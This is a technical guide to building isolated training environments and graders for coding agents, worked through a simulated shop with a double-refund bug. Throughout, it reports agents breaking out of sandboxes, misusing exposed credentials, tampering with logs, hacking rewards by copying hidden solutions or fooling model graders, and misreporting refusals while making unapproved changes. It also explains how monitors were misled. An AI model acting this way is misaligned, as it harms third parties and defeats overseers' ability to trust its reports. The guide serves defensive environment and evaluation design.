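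This rule makes real websites appear not to exist. An agent that diagnoses network faults would learn something false from that, so a task about such faults needs a larger list of simulated names, including some that fail or answer slowly.

The team should also make sure that no fictional name belongs to a real organisation. Two of the incidents at Irregular involved a fictional target that shared its name with a real website. The shop's invented customers need email addresses, and a made-up address may belong to someone. The team can register a few realistic domains for these addresses, so that nobody else receives the mail if a network rule fails.

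### Credentials and cloud accounts

The environment should create new credentials at the start of each episode and revoke them at the end. The payment clone accepts a key in the same format as the real provider's, so the shop's code needs no changes, but the real provider would reject it. Each program has only the keys it needs. These limits would have made OpenAI's message board harder to build, since the agents used a credential they all shared.

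Real keys may still be left by accident in the repository's history, in a configuration file inside the image or in the seed data. The team should search all three before saving the snapshot and revoke any working key it finds. Some applications need a real service to run, such as a language model that answers customers' questions. A program outside the environment can add the key to each request to that service, so that the agent never sees it. Anthropic now asks the companies that test its models to keep the keys for those models outside the environment too.

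Even if a team keeps its own keys out of the environment, an agent with internet access can find other people's credentials that the team never knew about. OpenAI's agents found exposed credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the internet, including 14 in one public dataset. This is another reason to close the network first.

A rented cloud machine can often obtain credentials for the account it belongs to. The environments should therefore run in an account used for nothing else, with no customer data, no production systems and no access to the company's other accounts, so that an agent that takes over a machine can reach only other training machines.

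Closing the network and keeping real credentials out both remove some real work from the task. The agent doesn't learn how to request access from a colleague or work with a cloud account that has ten years of forgotten settings. The team can simulate some of this work, for example by letting a key expire halfway through an episode and providing a proper way to renew it.

### The grader and the logs

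An agent that can reach the grader can change its own reward. In one of OpenAI's training runs, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library, but the setup left the original within reach, so the agent copied it and earned full reward. The grader, answer key and hidden tests should be kept outside the environment, and the grader should run on a saved copy of the final state after the agent has stopped.

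Wijk and colleagues analysed transcripts of agents' actions and found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with these records. About 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries, all on a small scale. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two findings may concern different copies of the logs, but the first is reason enough to record each command and network request from outside the environment.

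This measure reduces realism very little. Developers read logs, so the agent needs the shop's logs from the web application, the worker and PostgreSQL. It doesn't need the training system's logs, which no real shop would have.

### Stopping on an unexpected connection

In both OpenAI cases, the alarms worked but the response failed. Staff let the June evaluation continue, and the September run went on for hours. An alarm should therefore stop the run by default, and a person should decide whether to restart it. OpenAI's rules since August come close to this. Monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and staff should pause the run if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. A simple rule about connections can take effect in seconds because it doesn't require judging what the agent intended.

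Stopping a whole run at every alarm would make training impossible. If 1% of episodes set off a false one, a run of 10,240 episodes would stop about 100 times. Many programs contact the internet by themselves to check for updates or send usage statistics. The team can start the environment without an agent, list these attempts and switch them off in the programs' settings. After that, two rules are enough:

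1. If the network blocks an unexpected connection, end that episode and keep its final state for inspection.
2. If an unexpected connection succeeds, stop the entire run and disconnect every environment.

Blocked attempts are worth investigating because they can precede a successful one. In the September run, the network blocked the agent several times before the agent found the gap.

Anthropic uses a classifier, a model that reviews each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. If the agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a version of the classifier for training, modified to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. One way to do this is to leave flagged episodes out of training. The agent then gains nothing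 by crossing the boundary or hiding the attempt, but it also isn't directly taught that the attempt was wrong.

Monitors that read the agent's reasoning are useful but can be misled. Anthropic tested its monitors on the recorded incidents and found that a new kind, which reviews reasoning afterwards, would have missed the malicious package. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The live blocking monitors caught the same behaviour reliably. A network rule can't be misled this way, because it doesn't read the agent's reasoning. Replaying old incidents is a good test for any monitor. OpenAI did the same after a separate case involving a model it used internally, and its new system caught considerably more than the old one and missed only actions of low severity.

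This rule makes the environment less realistic because it ends the episode even when the agent has only mistyped an address. Outside training, a developer who did that would get an error and try again. The team can soften the rule by returning an ordinary error the first time the agent tries an obviously misspelled name.

### Tasks that a closed network makes impossible

Closing the network can push agents to look for a way out. The May incidents began with tasks whose files were out of reach, and the September one with a search tool that returned the wrong results. In OpenAI's tests on ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. The comparison doesn't prove that agents discussed these tasks because they were impossible, since the unsolved tasks also kept agents working longer,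 and OpenAI found that working longer by itself made agents more likely to join the board.

Every task should therefore have a known solution that works with the network closed. For the shop, the team should run its reference fix and reference correction of the orders inside the finished environment, with every rule in force. The team should also give the agent a way to finish when something is missing, such as reporting that a file is unavailable. The grader must accept that report when it is true.

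The agent's instructions matter too. Anthropic advises testers to write limits as instructions, such as telling the agent not to access the internet, rather than claiming there is no internet. If that claim is false, the agent may conclude that the real systems it finds are part of the exercise. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, its production software and instructions cut the tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. Instructions like these are easy to add and take away almost no realism, since employers also tell staff which systems they may touch. But they can't replace the network rules. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of the package incident, its newer models still took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model involved in the original incident.

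An agent that has spent thousands of episodes with a realistic clone of a payment provider at a real address may learn that such addresses are always fake. Nobody seems to have tested this risk. The model that published the malicious package took genuine security certificates as a sign of a simulation because it didn't recognise who had issued them. Anthropic looked for the origin of this kind of reasoning in training and found no single cause, so simulated environments are only a possible cause. Even so, it becomes more important that the network rules work as clones become more convincing.

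### Should agents train with any outside connection?

One reason to block network access completely is that even rare escape attempts add up over a training run. If an agent tries to leave the environment once in every 1,000 episodes, a run of 10,240 will contain about ten attempts, and a single success can harm a company that never agreed to take part. A closed network is also easier to check because any connection is a fault, whereas with limited access someone has to decide whether each request was legitimate.

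Agents have misused limited internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents live internet access in a hacking test. According to OpenAI, the agents had no explicit rules for using it, and an OpenAI model reused another company's exposed credential and registered accounts with outside providers. OpenAI's central web cache restricted what agents could do, but in May agents in training used it to create a repository on Hugging Face with other people's credentials.

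The argument for internet access is that real work depends on it. Developers search for error messages, read about changes in other companies' services and install packages released that week. A team can't store everything an agent might reasonably need, and each gap makes another task impossible. WebGym's results suggest that agents can learn useful skills from live public pages. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access in testing against its dangers, which implies that it doesn't think a complete block is always right.

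No known study compares coding agents trained with and without a live connection, so the benefit of live access is unmeasured. The nearest evidence favours closing the network, since Weblica's generated websites needed no connection and still prepared agents for live ones. The harm from live access is well documented, though mostly in evaluations that asked models to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. Agents in the May and September incidents also looked for a way out while working on a spreadsheet, a missing file and a search question, even though an agent with a task like repairing refund code has less reason to break into other systems than one told to attack something.

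On this evidence, any environment with a running application should be closed. Tasks about current public information can run separately, with no credentials in the environment, through a service that fetches pages from approved sites and cannot submit forms. OpenAI's August rules similarly limit internet access for high-risk work to a cached service and allow other research to fetch live pages only case by case.

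### Network rules for the shop

The model runs outside the environment and sends commands in, so the environment never needs to connect to the model or hold a key for it.

| Connection | Rule |
|---|---|
| Web application and worker to PostgreSQL and the queue | Allow inside the microVM |
| Worker to the payment provider's address | Send to the clone, with a key created for this episode |
| Web application and worker to the email service | Send to the mock, which records the message and delivers nothing |
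| Agent's terminal to the application, the database and the restart command | Allow |
| Agent's terminal to the payment clone | Allow payment searches only |
| Package installation | Read from a fixed, read-only disk |
| Provider's documentation | Read from a stored copy |
| Name lookups | Answer from a fixed list and never pass a request on |
| Commands from the training system | Allow on one channel, opened from outside |
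| Other episodes, the cloud account's internal services and the internet | Block, record and end the episode |

The team should test these rules before every run, because a change to an unrelated service can open a route that was previously closed. A short program can start one environment and try every connection in the table from each container. It should also try to reach an internet server that the team owns. Every forbidden attempt should fail and set off the alarm. A test alarm should also stop a small run automatically.

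Anthropic also recommends letting the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model should stop and report if it gets out. Episodes from this exercise should stay out of the training data, or the team will be rewarding the agent for finding ways to escape.

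## Writing tasks and grading them from the final state

With the network closed, the agent can change only what is inside the environment: the code, the database, the queue and the stand-ins' records. A grader can therefore judge success from the final state without relying on the agent's account, but the team has to know the correct result in advance.

### Writing a task against known data

Pandya and colleagues query the fixed seed data to get the correct result of each Echoverse task, called the reference. Lookup tasks have a reference answer, tasks that change something have a reference change, and some tasks have both.

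The instruction must contain everything the grader demands. Amazon AGI Lab calls "Buy a shirt" a poor task because it is vague, and prefers "Buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M." The longer version makes the agent filter and compare, and it gives the grader a definite result to look for. For the online shop, the instruction could be:

> Some customers have received the same refund twice. The refund worker is switched off. Fix the fault so that each approved refund is paid exactly once, then switch the worker back on. For every order already refunded twice, add the missing payment to the refunds table with the provider's payment number, and mark the order for review. Do not change any other records or contact the affected customers.

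The worker starts switched off so that any new double payment results from the agent's actions. The instruction doesn't mention giving each refund a unique key, because finding that fix is part of the task.

### What each grading method misses

| Method | What it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Whether the code behaves correctly in chosen cases | Untested behaviour, and the agent's changes to stored data |
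| Query on the final database | Whether the required records exist | Damage to other records, and whether the required ones existed from the start |
| Comparison of the database before and after | Every row that differs | Payments and emails outside the database, and damage the agent later reversed |
| Recorded service calls | Requests to each service | Changes by another route, such as direct SQL |
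| A model's judgement of the episode | Whatever appears in the transcript or screenshots | Effects that don't appear there, and false claims that sound convincing |

Checking only whether the agent reached the goal misses a lot of damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal, the agent also made a change the user had not authorised. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first, but the share was still 4.1% on the unambiguous tasks. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both reached the goal about 88% of the time, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of its runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%.

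The same benchmark's grader makes good use of recorded calls. It replays the successful changes on the starting data, checks whether the goal was met, and then checks each change against a separate list of what the user allowed. Requiring a fixed sequence of calls works less well. It rejects other valid ways of doing the task and doesn't prove that the intended change took place (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, *Agent-Diff*, 2026).

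A transcript can be wrong about whether the agent did damage. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested agents on a change that required a committee's approval. Models from one family made the change while declaring that they had refused. A grader that read the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal, because the change was visible only in the database. Claude Opus 4.6 made the unapproved change in only 5 of 32 runs, so a grader has to check for damage in every episode.

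### How Echoverse grades an episode

The grader in Echoverse combines a database comparison with a model that has a very narrow job:

1. The system keeps an untouched copy of the starting database and gives the agent another.
2. When the agent stops, a program lists every row that was added, changed or deleted.
3. For a task that changes data, a model receives this list and the reference change. For a lookup task, it receives the agent's answer and the reference answer.
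4. The model returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A task with both kinds of reference gets the lower of the two scores.

The grading model never receives the screenshots, the agent's actions or the agent's description of its work. The published prompts include the task's goal, although the report's main text mentions only the outcome and the reference. Comparing the final state with the starting data also prevents an agent from passing just because the right record already existed.

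Pandya and colleagues use a model to grade answers because an exact comparison would reject $288 when the database holds $287.62. But their prompt also allows counts that are only close and answers that contain more than the task asked for. Under that prompt, if the shop's agent had to list the double refunds, it could pass by listing every order. The shop's grader compares order numbers and exact amounts, which ordinary code can do.

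### Adding a list of permitted changes

The Echoverse prompt tells the model that extra changes are acceptable if the required one is present, so an agent that stars an email while marking it as read passes. This rule avoids punishing harmless differences, but an agent could also correct every affected order, delete another customer's refunds and still receive full reward.

Pysklo and colleagues grade each task against a complete list of expected database changes. Each entry names a table, the kind of change, conditions on the fields and the expected number of rows. Every difference between the starting and final databases must match an entry or involve only a field the grader ignores, such as the time of the last update. Any other change gives the task a score of zero.

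A team can add such a list to a grader like Echoverse's in four steps:

1. Run the environment without an agent and note which fields change by themselves. When Khurdi replayed identical actions, only columns holding clock times varied.
2. Run the reference solution and separate the changes the task requires from the application's normal side effects.
3. Run several other correct solutions and permit their legitimate differences. In the shop, one fix might build the unique key from the refund's number, while another stores a random key in a new column.
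4. Fail the episode if any change remains unexplained.

Without the third step, the list would become another test that rejects correct work. The finished check also needs testing. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes a study in which known damage was planted in every database system used, and the comparison had to find it before the experiment could begin.

How much harm unrequested changes do depends on the task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that an agent working in a terminal changed data in 9 of 465 tasks that only required it to look up information, or under 2%. But each task used only one platform, and in a connected application one wrong change can trigger others.

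### A reward for each step

An Echoverse episode in the reinforcement-learning run could last 50 turns, and the database comparison gives only one result at the end. Pandya and colleagues therefore added a second reward for each turn. GPT-4.1 looks at the screenshots and scores a turn 1 if the action took effect and the next turn built on it. Repeated actions, errors, aimless scrolling and stopping too early score 0. The researchers prompt the model to ignore the agent's description of what it did.

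Each turn's total is the sum of the episode's outcome and the turn's step reward, equally weighted. A productive turn gets 2 in a successful episode and 1 in a failed one, while a wasted turn gets 1 or 0. The system then subtracts the average total across all turns in the task's eight episodes. Unlike the method in the first section, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because that would give extra weight to groups that nearly always succeed or fail.

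Three rules keep the outcome in charge:

- If the outcome is wrong, the final turn gets no step reward, so the agent can't collect it by guessing when to stop.
- Ending an episode with the wrong outcome costs a further 0.1.
- The step reward applies only during training. The reported gain on new tasks counts outcomes alone.

These rules limit the influence of the step reward but don't remove it. If all eight episodes in a group fail, the agent learns only from differences in their step rewards, which the model assigns based on the screenshots. The experiments included no comparison run without step rewards, so their contribution to the gain is unknown.

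Amazon AGI Lab recommends rewarding intermediate milestones where a grader can verify them. The shop's grader can give this partial credit without a second model, because the share of affected orders that the agent has corrected is easy to calculate.

### Tests that reject correct work

In repository tasks, the tests usually come from the developers who made the original fix, and they often check for that particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

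The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different function name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description didn't mention. In one of these, the original code change fixed three problems and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

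OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and engineers identified 249. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that a first filter had flagged, so they would miss faults in the rest. Some tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

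Such a fault lowers a model's score in a benchmark, but in training it makes the model less likely to produce a correct solution again and favours episodes in which the model guessed the expected name. It can also reward memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its reasoning for one of them it recalled release notes that named the required parameter.

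The shop's tests should therefore put refund jobs in the queue and count the resulting payments. This works whatever the agent calls its functions.

### Reward hacking in software tasks

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a fault in the grader or environment instead of doing the task. Agents can do this by interfering with the grader or by finding something it fails to check. In two training cases described earlier, one agent copied a library it was supposed to rebuild, and another submitted short, invalid fixes that a model accepted.

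*Gaia2* (2026) documents a third, in a grader that used a model to judge text the agent wrote into an application. During training, the agent learned to fill this text with increasingly complicated code, which caused the model to wrongly approve it. Adding a check on the text's style stopped the behaviour. Echoverse's grader could have a similar weakness, since the list of database changes includes text the agent wrote.

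Weak graders are common in public collections. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) asked three leading models to look for exploits in 1,860 terminal tasks without showing them the graders' code. They found exploits in 22% of the tasks, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Because the models were told to cheat, the figures measure how many graders an agent could exploit, not how often agents do so unprompted.

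Wrong fixes can also pass the tests without deliberate cheating. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) ran 873 episodes from the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model from 2025. In 19.4% of them, the agent's fix passed the tests but behaved differently from the human fix in a situation the bug report described. It also found that stronger models expose more weaknesses. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing fix with different behaviour for 22.4% of 49 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. A team may therefore need to recheck a grader that seemed adequate for one model before training the next.

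Grading where the agent has no access prevents it from interfering. For code, hiding the test files isn't enough, because the tests have to run the agent's code, which may be able to change the result if both run in the same program. It is safer to copy the agent's source files into a clean installation, restore the original tests and settings, and run the code in a separate microVM. The grader then reads the effects from outside. In the shop, it counts payments in the provider's records instead of relying on a test program's report that everything passed.

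Separation doesn't fix a test that checks too little. The team has to add the missing check, and that check can be wrong too. In the same audit, 61.9% of the repair tests that models wrote failed on the correct human fix. The team should keep a new test only if it passes on the correct solution and fails on the exploit. They then need to repeat the search, because closing one gap often leaves others open.

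A team can measure the behaviour separately by deliberately leaving weaknesses in some test episodes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adapts a method that plants known exploits, such as a hidden solution file, and automatically flags any agent that uses one. The method detects only planted exploits, but it doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

### Separating the task writer from the checker

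When a single AI agent writes both the correct result and the grader, the grader tends to check how the agent produced that result instead of whether the task is done. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two agents. Its collection has 32,112 tasks (32,122 according to the project page) in 110 environments, of which 16 are desktop applications and 94 are imitation web applications.

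The first agent writes one program that creates the starting state and another that creates the finished state, on two separate virtual machines. The second agent writes the grader. It receives the task description and can inspect the state of both machines, but it can't read the first agent's programs or working files. A coordinator accepts the task only if five conditions hold:

1. The program for the starting state runs without errors.
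2. The program for the finished state does too.
3. The finished state earns a reward of exactly 1.
4. The starting state earns exactly 0.
5. The grader contains none of a list of forbidden shortcuts, such as returning a fixed score or giving credit because a file exists without reading it.

The agents get up to five rounds to agree. A group of models then votes on each task, and this vote removed about 3,100 tasks. Finally, a strong model attempts the tasks, and this step removed another 1,278 that were trivial or that the model never solved.

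Training on part of this collection raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and from 40.8% to 44.5% on WebArena, whose websites were not in the training set. The graders were therefore good enough for training to improve the model. But Wang and colleagues did not train a model on tasks made without the separation, so how much the separation contributed is unknown.

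The five conditions test the grader on only two states, and most episodes end between them. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a check of the final state can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive one that the agent later reversed. In the shop, an agent might delete the refunds table and rebuild it from a backup. The database comparison would show no difference, but a live shop would have been unable to pay refunds until the table was restored. Recording SQL statements outside the agent's reach lets the grader fail an episode for deleting a table, even if the agent later restores it.

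### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach most

In group-relative training, the outcome provides no training signal if every episode in a group gets the same reward. If the agent solves a task with probability p, the episodes in a group of eight all succeed with probability p⁸ and all fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, assuming they are independent. The group therefore contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

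| Chance of solving the task | Chance that eight episodes have mixed results |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 70% | 94% |
| 95% | 34% |

Amazon AGI Lab concentrates training on tasks that the agent currently solves about 30% to 70% of the time, and updates the selection as the agent improves. In that range, at least 94% of groups contain both successes and failures. Echoverse uses a simpler filter that runs once before training and keeps tasks that the model solved one to three times in four attempts. Four attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, so the filter discards one in eight tasks with a 50% rate and keeps 19% of those with a 5% rate.

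The formula counts useful groups but doesn't measure how much the agent learns from each one. A single success in a group of eight can be valuable, and methods that divide by the standard deviation give it a large advantage, about +2.6. But grader mistakes distort the rewards more on hard tasks. If a grader wrongly passes 2% of failed episodes, about 2% of the rewards are false on a task the agent solves half the time, compared with 28% on a task it solves 5% of the time.

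The full refund task may be too hard at first. The team can create easier versions from the same starting state, such as repairing only the code or correcting orders that the instruction already lists. It can move to the full task once the agent sometimes succeeds at these.

### The complete grader for the shop

When the agent submits its work, the system closes the agent's terminal and gives the worker a fixed time to finish the waiting refunds. The system then stops the services and saves the code, the database and the stand-ins' records. The grader runs four checks on copies of these.

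**1. The code pays each refund once.** The grader installs the agent's code in a clean microVM with a small database and a new copy of the payment clone. It sends refund jobs through the queue and counts the payments:

| Case | Required payments |
|---|---|
| The provider pays, but the confirmation is lost | 1 |
| The request is lost before the provider pays | 1 |
| The worker restarts between the first attempt and the retry | 1 |
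| The customer returns two items at the same price | 2 |

The grader also runs the repository's existing tests, leaving out any that the reference fix fails.

**2. The affected orders are correct.** The answer key lists each double refund with its missing payment. Every order on the list must have one new row in the refunds table, with the right payment number and amount, and a mark for review.

**3. No refund was paid twice.** The provider's records must show exactly one new payment for each refund that was waiting at the start, and no others. The grader counts payments rather than requests, because a correct retry sends a second request with the same key. At least one waiting refund must lose its first confirmation, or this check can't catch an agent that restarts the worker too early. The email log must contain one message for each of these refunds and no others.

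**4. No other rows changed.** The grader matches rows in the starting and final databases by their permanent identifiers and permits only these differences:

| Where | Permitted change |
|---|---|
| Refunds table | The new rows from check 2 |
| Orders table | The review mark on those orders |
| Waiting refunds | A change from waiting to paid, with the payment number |
| Job records | The worker's entries for the waiting refunds |
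| Database structure | New columns or tables for the fix, if all existing values stay the same |
| Any table | Time of last update |

The reward is 1 if all four checks pass and 0 otherwise. If too few episodes succeed, the team can give half the reward for the code and the other half in proportion to the orders corrected. Any second payment or forbidden change should still reduce the total to zero, because otherwise an agent could earn credit by marking every order for review.

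Before training, the team should run the grader on endings whose correct reward it already knows:

| Ending | Correct reward | Check that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | 1 | None |
| A correct fix that stores its key in a new column | 1 | None |
| No changes, but a report that claims success | 0 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| A fix that removes the retry | 0 | 1 |
| A correct fix, with the worker restarted before it was in place | 0 | 3 |
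| A correct fix, with a review mark on every order that has two payments | 0 | 4 |
| The reference solution, plus one deleted customer | 0 | 4 |

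## Testing that episodes repeat and finding faults in the environment

The seven prepared endings test whether the shop's grader gives the right reward once, on a lightly loaded machine. In training, the same task will run thousands of times on heavily loaded machines, and the reward must still depend only on what the agent did. Given the same starting state and the same actions, the environment should respond the same way every time. The agent's actions must still vary between episodes, because eight identical episodes provide no learning signal for group-relative training.

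The agent itself varies a lot between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 episodes from three models on SWE-bench Verified. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most likely next token. Running the agent twice and comparing the rewards is therefore a poor test of the environment. A better test is to replay a fixed list of recorded commands without the model.

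### Sources of variation

| Source | What can differ in the shop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | An episode that crosses midnight triggers the nightly clean-up | Set the date, time and time zone at every reset |
| Random numbers | New refunds get different keys, and some lists come back in a different order | Fix the starting value of every generator, including the one Python uses for hashing |
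| Package versions | A newer library retries failed requests more often | Install only from the fixed, read-only disk |
| Start order | The worker starts before PostgreSQL and gives up | Start from a snapshot of running services, or wait until each service answers a real request |
| Background jobs | A scheduled job changes orders while the agent is reading them | Switch off jobs that no workflow needs, and run the others on the environment's clock |
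| Parallel writes | The web application and the worker update an order in either sequence | Match rows by identifier, and accept every result that correct code can produce |
| Network delay | A refund times out in one episode and not in another | Let the payment clone set each delay from the refund's identifier |
| Processor and memory limits | The host kills PostgreSQL during a large query | Reserve enough for normal work, set the kill limit higher and record every kill |

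*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) measured how common such problems are in repository tasks by running each task's reference fix three times, with new random seeds and shuffled test orders, and discarding tasks whose results differed. This removed 6.8% of SWE-Gym's tasks and 9.4% of SWE-rebench's. In SWE-Gym, the main causes were the order of items in Python sets, randomised hashing and hidden time-zone conversions, all of which belong to the first two rows of the table. Small containers have few services, so the figures provide little evidence about problems with start order or background jobs. No known study measures those problems in full-stack training environments.

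A running application can also make episodes differ, because its worker keeps running while the model thinks. If the model takes 5 seconds to reply in one episode and 40 in another, the worker finishes a different number of refunds before the next command, even if the agent chooses the same actions in both. The environment can avoid this by pausing while the model thinks and letting a fixed amount of time pass for each command. The worker's time limits must then follow the environment's clock too. Pausing makes the environment somewhat less realistic, because the agent never learns that more jobs finish when it thinks for longer.

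### How resource limits change scores

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) has the clearest measurements of what the last row describes. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. In the strictest setting, each container got exactly the memory and processor time that the benchmark recommends for its task, and the system killed any container that exceeded its allocation.

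| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes. The score hardly changed because most of the crashed episodes would have failed anyway. Beyond three times, the score rose faster than the crashes fell, so the resources were helping agents solve tasks. In one statistics task, some models start by installing large data-science libraries. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and succeed under either limit. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by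 1.54 points.

These are test scores, but a tight limit would probably also affect what an agent learns, since training would favour methods that use few resources. A tight limit is therefore a mistake unless the agent will later work on small machines, where such methods are useful. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. For the shop, a team could guarantee 4 GB per episode and start with a limit of 12 GB. If all 128 episodes reached that limit together, they would need about 1.5 TB, so the team should also check how often episodes peak at the same time.

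Infrastructure problems can also lead a team to skip tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI left 23 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems out of its evaluation of o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure difficulties.

### Variation to keep on purpose

If an environment repeats perfectly, the agent can learn to rely on details that may not hold elsewhere. If every refund confirmation in the shop arrives within two seconds, the agent may learn to write code that waits only three seconds. If the same refunds time out in every episode, it may memorize which refund numbers fail.

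The environment can meet both demands by keeping conditions the same within a group of eight episodes and changing them the next time the task comes up. The training system picks one random number for each group, and the environment uses it to set the delays, the starting time, the customers' names and which confirmations are lost. Recording the number lets the team recreate any episode. The answer key has to come from the same number, since different lost confirmations can produce different double refunds. The team should also reserve some numbers for testing only.

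Delays, job order and page layout are worth varying because they also vary in the real shop. Leftover files and host overload come from the training system, so the team should eliminate them.

### Five acceptance tests

The tests run in this order because each relies on the ones before it. The log entries are invented examples of a failure in the shop.

To test whether episodes repeat, a developer can reset two copies of the environment and compare every database row, waiting job, payment record and file before sending a command. The developer then replays the same recorded commands in both copies and compares their state again.

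```
refunds   refund 5120   copy A: waiting    copy B: paid
queue                   copy A: 214 jobs   copy B: 213 jobs
worker                  copy A: off        copy B: off
```

The worker is off in both copies, as the task requires, but in copy B it issued one refund before the start script switched it off. This can happen because the script launches every service before switching the worker off. Saving the snapshot with the worker already off removes the fault.

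**2. Run an empty episode, which must fail.** The test program submits without doing anything.

```
commands: 0   reward: 0
check 1 failed   check 2 failed   check 3 failed   check 4 failed
customers   96 rows deleted   by: nightly_cleanup
```

The reward of 0 is correct, and the first three checks should fail. But the fourth, which looks for forbidden changes, should pass because the agent made none. A background job deleted the rows, so even an agent that did everything right would get 0.

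**3. The reference solution must pass every time in repeated runs.** It should use the same commands and pages as the agent, because a solution that writes directly to the database could pass even if a button the agent needs is broken.

```
run 37 of 59   reward: 0
check 3 failed   refund 5190: no new payment
queue            refund 5190: still waiting when grading began
```

The grader gives the worker a fixed time to finish, which was too short on a busy machine. It should instead wait until the queue is empty, up to a generous time limit.

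**4. Running neighbouring episodes in parallel to look for leaks.** Each episode writes a unique mark into its files, database and payment records, then searches for the other episodes' marks. One episode should also deliberately fill its disk, use all the processor time it can get and delete the refunds table. The reference solution must still pass in the others.

```
episode 12   payment search for order 88213
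             result: payment e07-0031
```

The payment number carries the mark of episode 7, so two episodes are using the same payment clone.

**5. Restart under load.** This test restarts PostgreSQL, the worker and one host machine while 128 episodes replay recorded commands. It passes only if no saved refund disappears and no customer gets a second payment because of the restart.

```
14:02:09   worker     database refused the connection, stopping
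14:02:11   postgres   ready
14:06:30   grader     reward: 0, 214 refunds unpaid
```

The first fault is that the worker stopped two seconds before the database was ready. The second is that the training system recorded this infrastructure failure as the agent's failure. The team should also test killing the grader halfway through grading, because if an interrupted grader returns 1 by default, an agent could earn full reward by making grading slow enough to time out.

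The team should repeat all five after any change to the image, seed data, payment clone, grader or host machines. During training, it can add one reference run and one empty run to each update. This requires two environments beyond the usual 128 and produces 80 runs of each kind over 80 updates.

### How many clean runs are enough

If the reference solution fails at random in 5% of runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is 0.95ⁿ. After 58 runs this is 5.1%, and after 59 it is 4.8%. A team therefore needs 59 clean runs to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

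| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Groups of eight correct episodes with a false failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 57% |
| 5% | 59 | 34% |
| 1% | 299 | 8% |

Most collections use far fewer runs. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) builds each environment three times and requires the reference solution to give the same results each time. Li and colleagues also used three runs. A task that fails 5% of the time passes all three runs 86% of the time. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) mentions only "several" runs. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) runs each repository's tests once on the unmodified code, after excluding three projects known for problems such as unstable network access. Golubev and colleagues come close to the target with 50 runs, which rule out failure rates above 5.8%.

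Research on ordinary software testing has used far more repeat runs. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) uses data from 24 Java projects, whose test suites an earlier team ran 10,000 times each. The runs took more than five years of computing time and found 810 flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code, in 22 of the projects. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) also used 10,000 runs and cautions that even this many can miss rare cases. It kept the tests in a fixed order, so it could also miss tests that fail only when they run after a specific other test.

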